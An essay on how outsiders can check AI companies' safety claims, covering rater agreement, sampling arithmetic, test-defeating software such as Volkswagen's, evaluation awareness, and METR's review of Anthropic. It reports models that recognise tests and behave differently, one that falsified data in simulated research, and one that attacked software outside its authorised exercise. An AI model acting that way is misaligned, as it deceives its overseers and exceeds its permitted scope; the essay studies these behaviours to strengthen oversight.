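| Meta | 5% (4) | 21% (3) | 1.10 (5) | 1.32 (4) |
| xAI | 3% (5) | 16% (5) | 1.17 (4) | 0.65 (5) |

Every rater puts Anthropic first and xAI fourth or fifth. In the three 2025 columns, the rank correlation is 0.7 between Stelling and colleagues and each of the other two raters, and 0.8 between those two. With only five companies, these correlations are weak evidence of agreement, though they look higher than those between ESG ratings. Two random rankings of five companies would have a correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time.

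The raters agree less on the size of the gaps between companies. AI Lab Watch scores Anthropic nine times as high as xAI, and Google DeepMind four times as high as Meta. Stelling and colleagues score Anthropic only about twice as high as xAI, and Google DeepMind one point below Meta.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the ratings cover. AI Lab Watch gives 14% of its weight to helping safety research, on which Google DeepMind scores 56% and Meta 28%, whereas Stelling and colleagues don't consider research output. They also mark down vague wording, and they found more of it in Google DeepMind's framework than in Meta's.

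The choice of weights matters little for AI Lab Watch, as it did for the ESG raters. If its seven categories counted equally, no company's score would change by as much as two points, and the only change in the ranking would be a tie between Meta and xAI. But weights can decide the order when scores are close. Stelling and colleagues count four areas equally and put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, but if the safeguards area counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.6 to 21.

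The July 2026 index's grade for safety frameworks may be a case of measurement disagreement. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but its own reviewers did the grading and put Google DeepMind (C) slightly ahead of Meta (C−). They may have judged the same material differently from SaferAI. But companies had revised their frameworks in the meantime, so part of the difference may be real. The SaferAI scores in the table also predate Anthropic's February 2026 framework, which the index's reviewers criticised for weakening earlier commitments to pause development. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and anyone judging a company today should use that version.

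### Why agreement can verify nothing

All four raters put Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations because they relied heavily on what the companies had published. The institute writes that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". It also reused SaferAI's evidence on frameworks and AI Lab Watch's record of safety research, so it partly relied on other raters' reading of the published material.

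A false or incomplete document misleads every rater who trusts it in the same direction. For example, ten people who copied MORSECORP's security score of 104 from the government's system would all have agreed on the wrong score. Agreement between two raters is therefore weak evidence for a company's claim if they would still have agreed had the company's own account been false.

Anthropic's contractor platforms show how this happens without bad faith. The institute's evidence cutoff was 3 June 2026, but Anthropic did not disclose the missing filters until August. No rater working from public documents in June could have known about them, so adding more such raters would not have helped.

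Close agreement did not make credit ratings reliable either. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the main agencies all gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

Raters who grade safety frameworks give companies credit for commitments even if the companies break them. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. For many Chinese models, there is no such commitment to grade. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a review of 857 models from nine leading developers. Only 31 had a published safety result that the reviewers could match to the model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have run tests privately, so a low rating in such cases mostly reflects a lack of public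 information.

Agreement means more when the raters use different kinds of evidence. One area of the July 2026 index draws on outside benchmarks, in which researchers test the models themselves, and also covers matters such as privacy and military use. Meta got a D− in that area while Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C−, although Meta scored higher than both overall. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that compares how models behave as agents. The differences were large, and open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, did worst. If a developer ranks highly both there and in a rating of its documents, the two results support each other much more than two readings of the same framework would. Such cases are worth looking for because, according to the Stanford HAI report, independent tests do not always confirm what developers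 report.

### What averaging recovers

Defenders of ratings can answer that noisy ratings are still useful when combined, because many of the errors cancel out if each rater makes separate mistakes. The ESG data give this some support. The raters' scores correlated at only 0.36 on water and 0.38 on energy, but at 0.53 on the environment as a whole, as errors in different directions partly offset each other.

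A standard formula shows how much averaging can help. With *k* raters whose scores correlate at *r* on average, the correlation between their average score and the thing they all measure is

√( *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) )

For one ESG rater with *r* at 0.54, this gives 0.73. For the average of six it gives 0.94, which is a big improvement.

"The thing they all measure" may include more than safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of the variation in each rater's scores reflects how safe companies really are, 24% reflects how well they write about safety, and 46% is the rater's own error. The raters' scores then correlate at 0.54, as before, because they share the first two parts. One rater's scores would correlate with real safety at 0.55. The average of six would reach 0.70, and no number of raters would get beyond 0.75, because averaging removes only the errors that raters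 don't share. Nobody knows the real shares for AI companies. If good writing accounts for a small part, averaging works nearly as well as its defenders hope.

Averaging is therefore reasonable for sorting companies into broad groups. The existing ratings are good enough to show that Anthropic discloses more about its safety work than xAI does, but not to settle whether Meta or Google DeepMind is safer. They are also little help in judging whether a particular coverage claim is true. For that, a checker will learn more from the category-level notes. Stelling and colleagues publish a score, quotations and reasons for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so the checker can see which sentence earned the credit and then ask the company for evidence that it does what the sentence describes.

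### What the EU requires of ESG raters

Since July 2026 an EU regulation has governed firms that sell ESG ratings in the Union. Raters based there need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority, and raters from elsewhere need some form of recognition. Raters have to publish their methods, main assumptions and types of data source. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance scores into one figure has to disclose the weight of each. The regulation also restricts raters' sale of other services, such as consulting, and the authority can impose fines.

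It does not tell raters what method to use, so their scores can continue to differ. Differences in weights explained only 6% of the disagreement in 2014, so disclosing weights is less useful than the rules on methods and data. Those rules may help an investor find out why two raters scored the same category differently. But a rater can comply and still rely on figures that nobody has checked.

The regulation was written for ESG ratings, and AI safety raters have no equivalent. Some already publish more than the regulation would require. SaferAI publishes all its criteria, weights and reasons. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and lets each reviewer decide how much weight to give an indicator. Outsiders can therefore read the evidence but cannot work out how the reviewers reached a C+.

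## Testing a sample of the claim

A rating seldom shows whether a particular coverage claim is true, but a checker can often find out by testing a small part of it. In a method called discovery sampling, auditors draw items at random from a list, inspect each one, and use the result to judge how many of the other items would fail. PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling*, a manual from a US government laboratory, applies the method to surfaces that an inspector divides into equal squares. The method also suits coverage claims, because a framework is already a list of items that a checker can sample.

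### Drawing from a finite list

Suppose a list has *N* items, *D* of them would fail, and the checker draws *n* at random without putting any back. The chance that no drawn item fails is

(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

If two of ten items would fail, a checker who tests three at random has a 47% chance (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8) of seeing all three pass.

The vendor that advertised 95% coverage had mapped 95 of the 100 requirements it kept in scope. The checker has to decide what counts as a failure before drawing anything, because every one of the 95 passes if "covered" only means "mapped". Most buyers would expect at least a control that exists and is switched on, and this vendor has one for 60 requirements. If the advertised figure were true in that sense, five requirements would fail. In reality 40 would. The checker draws ten:

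| Failures in ten draws | Chance if 5 of the 100 fail | Chance if 40 of the 100 fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 0.4% |
| One or more | 42% | 99.6% |
| Two or more | 8% | 96% |
| Three or more | 0.7% | 85% |

Three failures would happen less than 1% of the time if the claim were true, so they are good grounds for rejecting it. One failure is only weak evidence against it, since an honest vendor would have at least one in 42% of such tests.

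Supporting the claim takes much more work, because the checker has to rule out that six or more requirements would fail. If exactly six would fail, 38 draws would all be clean 5.2% of the time, and 39 draws 4.7% of the time. The checker therefore needs 39 clean draws to support the claim at 95% confidence, meaning that a false claim would pass less than 5% of the time. For a very large list, the checker needs 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%.

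Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, gives a shortcut that works on a pocket calculator:

sample size ≈ N × (1 − e^(−3/D))

With 100 items and six failures, this gives 39 items. If the checker returned each item to the list after drawing it, about 3 × 100 ÷ 6 = 50 draws would be enough. Some of those draws would repeat an item, leaving about 39 different ones.

An honest vendor with exactly the five gaps it admits to would pass the 39-draw test, which allows no failures, only 8% of the time. A fairer test is to ask the vendor which 95 requirements it counts as covered and draw only from those. An honest vendor should then have no failures, and a single failure shows that the true number is below 95. If 42 draws from the 95 are all clean, the checker can say with 95% confidence that fewer than five of the 95 would fail, which supports a claim of "at least 91 of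 100".

These numbers are correct only if inspectors recognize every failure in the sample. If they miss one in five, they would find no failures in 39 draws from a list with six about 10% of the time, rather than 4.7%.

### Testing a percentage

Some claims give a rate instead of a list, such as "blocks 99% of unauthorised payments". If 1% got through, all 300 payments in a 300-trial test would be blocked 4.9% of the time, so the checker needs about 300 trials without a failure to support the claim with 95% confidence. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives the same figure for showing that fewer than 1% of a factory's products have a fault. If one payment gets through, the checker needs about 473 trials in total, and if two get through, about 628.

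Refuting the claim takes far fewer trials than confirming it. If the product really blocked 99%, two or more failures in 20 trials would happen only 1.7% of the time. A checker with a small budget should try to refute the claim and stop early if failures accumulate. The checker should write down the stopping rule beforehand, because someone who keeps testing until a bad run appears will eventually get one.

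The 300 trials support the claim only for the kind of input the checker tried. If all of them were small card payments, they reveal little about bank transfers. Three hundred near-copies of one request may provide little more evidence than a single trial, because the product is likely to treat them all alike. The same arithmetic applies to safety filters, but testing those is a job for specialists with the vendor's permission.

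### Choices that change the result

The arithmetic works only if the checker draws the sample. A vendor with 60 working controls can show ten of them every time. The vendor should first hand over the complete numbered list. The checker should pick from it with a random number generator and announce each pick shortly before testing it, because with two weeks' notice the vendor could build the missing controls.

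A purely random sample may miss the most serious requirements. In the vendor's full framework, 12 of the 120 requirements were the most serious, so ten random draws would include one of them on average. It is better to test all 12 and draw a random sample from the rest. The checker then has to report the two results separately, because a failure rate among hand-picked requirements doesn't apply to the whole list.

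*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a mixture of this kind for AI test results that developers submit themselves. An independent evaluator would re-run 2% of submissions, including at least one from every submitting organisation per cycle, with the rest weighted towards scores close to a disqualifying level. If a re-run fell outside the reported margin of error, someone would have to resolve the difference. Covering every organisation is the most useful part. For an organisation with many submissions, a 2% chance of a re-run deters little on its own, since the penalty for a false result would have to exceed 50 times the gain from it.

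The checker also has to choose between the vendor's test questions and new ones. Public test questions sometimes end up in a model's training data, and the model can then answer them from memory. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes how Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 regularly solved the easy problems, but only those added before 5 September 2021. A score on the older problems would have greatly exaggerated its ability to program.

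Running the vendor's own questions is still worthwhile because it shows whether anyone else can reproduce the figure. New questions show whether the figure holds beyond those questions. They may also be harder, so the checker should give them to an older model or a competitor's model as well.

A vendor's demonstration may run on stricter settings than customers get. For example, Microsoft's toolkit can either block an action or only log it, so a test in blocking mode doesn't show how the toolkit behaves for a customer who left it in logging mode. The checker should use an ordinary account with either the default settings or those the buyer intends to use.

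Test results also depend on the number of attempts. A control that stops 99% of single attempts has only a 37% chance of stopping all of 100 independent attempts. Extra attempts can also make a product look better than it is. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time has a 94% chance of getting it right at least once in three independent tries, so an accuracy figure should include the number of tries.

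### Methane leaks and Volkswagen's diesel cars

Outside measurements have contradicted environmental self-reports by wide margins. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates methane leaks from oil and gas production mainly from reports that companies file, according to Volcovici. Researchers from Stanford University, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and elsewhere took 986,238 measurements from aircraft over six producing areas. They estimated that 2.95% of the gas leaks, nearly three times the EPA's estimate of 1.01%, as Michigan Public (2024) reported.

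A separate project, MethaneAIR, made 32 flights over 12 oil and gas basins in 2023. The Environmental Defense Fund's *New Data Show U.S. Oil & Gas Methane Emissions Over Four Times* reports that emissions were more than four times the EPA's estimates for the same areas and eight times the companies' own targets. The Environmental Defense Fund is a campaign group and led the project, but the Stanford result supports the same conclusion.

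Satellite measurements show the same pattern in other countries. Ehret, De Truchis and colleagues (2021), in *Global Tracking and Quantification of Oil and Gas Methane Emissions*, measured more than 1,200 emissions by satellite, and note that regional measurements have repeatedly shown national inventories to be too low. Part of the reason may be that a few enormous leaks, many of them intermittent, account for much of the gas. *Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Methane Ultra-Emitters* (2021) calls their sources "super-emitters". A company that reports typical emissions from typical equipment would miss these leaks without lying.

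Sampling can also miss the worst sites. In one survey in New Mexico, fewer than 4% of sites emitted half of the methane. An inspector who visited ten random sites there would have about a two-in-three chance of finding none of them. The choice of region also mattered in the Stanford study. The area with the lowest leak rate lost less than 1%, and if the researchers had flown only there, they would have confirmed the EPA's estimate.

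Volkswagen defeated testing in another way, by selling diesel cars from 2008 to 2015 with software that detected the standard laboratory test and switched on the full emissions controls only during the test. Researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation and West Virginia University measured the cars on ordinary roads, where some emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. In September 2015 the EPA accused the company of breaking the Clean Air Act.

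Repeating the laboratory test a thousand times would have given clean results every time, because the test sampled only one kind of driving. But a gap between laboratory and road emissions doesn't prove cheating. Some other manufacturers' diesel cars also polluted far more on the road, and not all of them contained manipulated software.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can also behave differently when it is being tested, possibly without its developer intending it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues studied 15 models and found that internal activity differed more clearly between tests and ordinary use in the larger ones.

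Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the same signal in six models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, each model scored above 0.7 at its best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no mention of being tested.

Some of this recognition may be shallower than it sounds. Heidari and colleagues compared real conversations with mathematics problems and quiz questions, which look different even to a model with no notion of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that some open models, which had mostly learned what a benchmark looks like, could no longer recognize tests once the format didn't give them away.

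Asking a model what it noticed, or reading its reasoning, is an unreliable way to find out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the share of interactions in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A reader who saw only the unprompted figures would conclude that the newer model noticed tests less often.

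Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), who report those figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it believed it was under evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They checked whether three families of tools that read a model's internal activity could predict when the sign would appear. None did so reliably, although the model relied on conspicuous cues, which should have made the task easier.

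That model used the sign in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a general-knowledge quiz, in 14.8% of its answers to real users' conversations, and in 5% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. If other models behave the same way, recognition distorts quiz-style accuracy figures more often than refusal figures, but one specially trained model is weak evidence that they do.

The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed:

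- Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, found that a reasoning model sometimes recognised a safety test unprompted and then behaved more safely.
- *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) likewise associates awareness with more refusals, but only as a correlation. A request that is obviously harmful might both look like a test and invite a refusal.
- *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful prompts when real-world consequences seem absent. In that case the test makes the model look worse than it is.
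- In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, telling models that a request was hypothetical cut outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. Of 140 combinations of model and framing, only 21 showed a statistically significant effect.
- Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which adding or removing stated awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open models.

Removing mentions of testing from a model's reasoning may not remove the behaviour, however. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add a particular kind of note to their code more often in test-like settings. After they suppressed every detectable mention of testing in the main model's reasoning, it still added the note more often in those settings than in ordinary use, by 7 percentage points. In a smaller model the gap was 65.3 points. Because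 the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the result shows that such a gap can persist even when a model's reasoning doesn't mention testing, but it is not evidence that commercial models have one.

Outside evaluators have begun to discount their own good results because models may recognize that they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of another advanced model because it mentioned being tested so often.

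OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Apollo's finding that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The large number of runs makes Astra's 0.17% rate precise, but not necessarily representative of how it behaves outside tests. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at another. Apollo, which had three days, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, which is whether it pursues the aims its developers intend.

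### Tests that look like ordinary use

The remedy in Volkswagen's case was to drive the cars on the road, and OpenAI has tried something similar. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test in which the company takes a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer from each, and has a new model write a replacement. Graders then check the replacements for misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI can run the same graders on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

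When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of real traffic as a test, compared with 5.1% of simulated traffic and almost 100% of traditional tests. In Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' paper on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases where its rate changed substantially. Tests built from deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13.

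The method has large errors as well. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.4 would use a browser as a calculator while presenting it as a web search in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues also found that, averaged over all categories, the forecasts did no better than assuming no change from the previous model. They left out business customers and users who had opted out of data sharing, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

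Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because the tester has to imitate the tools they use. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so part of the difference may be due to Astra rather than the simulation.

An outside checker has no access to private conversations but can use a public collection. OpenAI tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public set of real chats, and the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. That is accurate enough to spot a claim that is wrong by a factor of ten. A buyer can also use its own staff's past requests, with personal details removed, since the product will handle similar ones. It also helps to run some tasks both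 with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results.

### Independent re-tests of AI figures

Outsiders seldom re-test the figures that AI developers publish, even though regulators have started to challenge some accuracy claims. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. Only eight included any third-party evaluation, and in only eight had the developers re-run competing models under the same conditions as their own. Twenty-two copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports, so a difference between two models' scores could come from how each team ran the test.

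Outside results often lack the details needed to repeat them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 5,079 results from eight organisations on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge quiz, and 98% of them were missing at least one basic setting. Of 401 models, 383 had only third-party results, six had only the developer's, and 12 had both. Six models had scores from different sources that differed by more than the project's threshold.

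The best evidence against widespread exaggeration comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It estimates models' abilities twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers publicise and once from benchmarks they don't. If developers trained for the publicised tests or reported them selectively, the first estimate should be higher, but there was no statistically significant difference. This is reassuring about capability scores but is weaker evidence about safety, because far fewer outsiders repeat safety tests, and a benchmark counted as publicised if a leading developer had reported it even once.

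Some errors are found only because the developer rechecks its own results. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, 19 days after release because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. An outsider who re-ran the test in the first two weeks might have got a different score, with no way to tell whose setup was wrong. A checker whose result differs from the developer's should therefore exchange settings with the developer before drawing any conclusion.

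UK AISI's work on Astra is closer to an independent test of a safety claim. In its summary, OpenAI describes Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. AISI gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment, and Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

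The two accounts are compatible, since a model can improve and still overstep. But a customer who writes vague instructions should give more weight to the 60 than to the 2, and 2 in 500 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.3%. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions. If the model attacked only because it thought the targets were fake, it could be safer in practice than the test suggests.

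### Where sampling fails

Sampling is a poor way to look for rare, severe harms. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses takes about three million trials without a failure. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

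The simulation of 54,218 Astra coding tasks produced no flags at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader plan against its intentions. The true rate could still be one in 18,000. For harms of this kind, the checker should examine the control itself and have specialists try to defeat it, since one success by an expert is more informative than thousands of ordinary trials.

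A test also needs a requirement that a product could fail. The EU AI Act's "appropriate levels" of accuracy set no threshold, so two careful people could inspect the same product and disagree. The checker can agree on a number with the vendor before drawing the sample and report the result against that number only. If the vendor won't name one, the requirement should be counted separately as untestable, because counting it as a pass would inflate the pass rate and counting it as a failure would be unfair to the vendor.

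Finally, the vendor may change the product during the test. If it updates the model after 150 of 300 clean trials, only the last 150 apply to the product on sale, and they support a failure rate below 2%, not 1%. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, so its figures may not match the released model exactly. Evaluators who work inside an AI company may be able to test the released version. Other checkers can ask the vendor to keep one version fixed. They can also record its identifier with every trial and repeat the first 20 trials on the last day. If those results have changed, the checker has to start again.

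## Choosing who checks, who pays and what they may see

Some tests need access that only the claimant can grant, for example to logs, unreleased models or staff. An outside checker who gets this access has a reason to keep the claimant happy. A large experiment on pollution audits in western India measured how badly this can distort a check and the extent to which better incentives can correct it.

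### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, and auditors that filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

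Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit such audits. They chose about half at random and changed four things for them:

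- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits are the backchecks. Auditors knew the rate but not which plants the colleges would visit.
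- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors, to find out how accurate audits were under the old system.

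Under the old system, auditors reported about 84% of readings as within the legal limit, but the backchecks found that only 56% were. Auditors had therefore falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% above it. The backchecks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

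The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. The gap between auditors and backchecks disappeared for air pollutants, but for water pollutants it only shrank from 27 percentage points to about 11. Some auditors still reported suspicious numbers, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings at the treated plants fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants where it had the new incentives. So even if honest firms were keener to join the new system, that doesn't explain the result.

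About six months after the last audits, the treated plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread of readings between plants). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which face the harshest penalties. The regulator already acted on violations, and had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Honest reports might have had much less effect if nobody had acted on them.

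The researchers introduced all four changes together, so they could not measure what each contributed. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that accuracy pay helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Backchecks alone are weak if a reputation for leniency still wins clients, a higher fee alone leaves room for side payments, and random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work. An AI company that adopts only one of the four can't assume it will get close to the 80% reduction.

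The result also depends on the measurement being repeatable. Two engineers with the same equipment can sample the same chimney ten days apart and expect similar numbers. A backcheck of an AI evaluator can likewise repeat a jailbreak test, but it can do little to verify a judgement that a risk is "low".

### Raters with a stake in the companies they rate

Credit rating agencies provide a longer record of what happens when the payer changes. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' 1970s ratings of the same bonds and reported in 2012 that Moody's ratings were higher during the years when only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match. This is good evidence that who paid affected the ratings, because Moody's ratings show what would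 probably have happened to S&P's without the switch.

John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang studied 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans that banks cut into slices and sell. They found that before April 2007 about 91% of the bundles with top-rated slices met only the agency's standard for the next grade down. This shows how lax the ratings were, but the study had no investor-paid agency for comparison, so it doesn't prove that fees were the cause. In related work that Duflo and colleagues cite, the same researchers found that the agency's internal surveillance team judged these products more accurately than the team closer to the business.

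ESG raters mostly sell to investors rather than to the companies they rate, so their conflict of interest is less direct. Moody's bought the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris in 2019, and S&P took over RobecoSAM's ratings business soon afterwards. Xuanbo Li, Yun Lou and Liandong Zhang later found that, after the purchases, the two raters gave higher scores to companies that were already paying the new owners for credit ratings. The higher scores also predicted later ESG news less well. None of these companies had to pay for the ESG score itself. Whoever chooses a checker should therefore ask about everything the checker's parent company sells to the claimant, as well as the checker's fee.

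### Four decisions for an AI claim

A vendor that picks its own checker can pick a lenient one, and the checker understands this without being told. Customers could choose the checker instead, or it could be drawn by lot from a list of qualified evaluators. There may be only two or three qualified evaluators for a given AI claim, but even a draw between two prevents the vendor from dismissing a checker it dislikes.

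Customers of the same vendor could pool the money for a check. Ten of them, for example, could each pay a tenth of a flat fee agreed before anyone sees a result. They should also compare the fee with the days of work it has to cover. If a checker offers to test 120 requirements for the price of one day's work, probably nobody will test them. Such a market could produce reports like the SOC 2 reports in which auditors allegedly signed pre-written conclusions.

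Somebody also has to check the checker. Backchecks at a rate of 20% deter an auditor with many clients much better than one with few. If an auditor files 15 reports and each has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, the chance that at least one gets checked is

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%

If one assessment in five is chosen at random for backchecking, an evaluator who writes three reports has only a 49% chance of having any of them backchecked. Very few evaluators work on the leading AI models, and each has a handful of clients, so it makes sense to backcheck part of every assessment instead. For example, if a checker tests 40 of a vendor's requirements, a second checker could repeat eight of them, chosen at random. If the first checker wrongly passed ten of the 40, there is a 92% chance that the eight include at least one of those ten. If it wrongly passed three, the chance is 50%.

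The colleges in Gujarat held certificates for a different class of plant, so they never competed with the auditors they were checking. The second checker of an AI company's claims should also have nothing to gain from embarrassing or protecting the first checker.

The remaining decision is who controls publication. If the claimant can block a report, the public will see mostly favourable ones, even if the checkers are honest. A company may have good reasons to withhold some details, but the checker needs at least the right to say that something is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it.

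### METR inside Anthropic

METR's arrangements with Anthropic have changed quickly on this last point. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Readers have to take that on trust, because the terms would also have allowed Anthropic to suppress a harsher review.

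Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that Anthropic had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

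Anthropic argues that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so evaluators should see it but publish reasoned conclusions instead of the raw material. It also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. SecureBio and Accenture are among the evaluators that work with Anthropic.

METR assessed Anthropic under such an arrangement between August and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as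 it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty was large, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or three times.

The access also let METR compare a public claim with the company's private version of it. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

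Anthropic's sentence may have been accurate, but the claim was still inflated, because a reader would have expected a wider margin. The public report gave readers no way to learn how close to the line the company thought it was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's access had been similarly useful with the February report. In its original review, METR found that Anthropic's summary of its staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and the survey was small enough for one answer to matter.

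Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress.

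Anthropic's reason is believable, because details of how a laboratory speeds up its research would be valuable to its rivals. But the most informative evidence is often the most sensitive, so a rule that protects sensitive information will tend to remove what a reader needs. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator, bound by the same secrecy, read the unredacted version and publish only whether it agrees. This would check the reasoning, though not the measurements.

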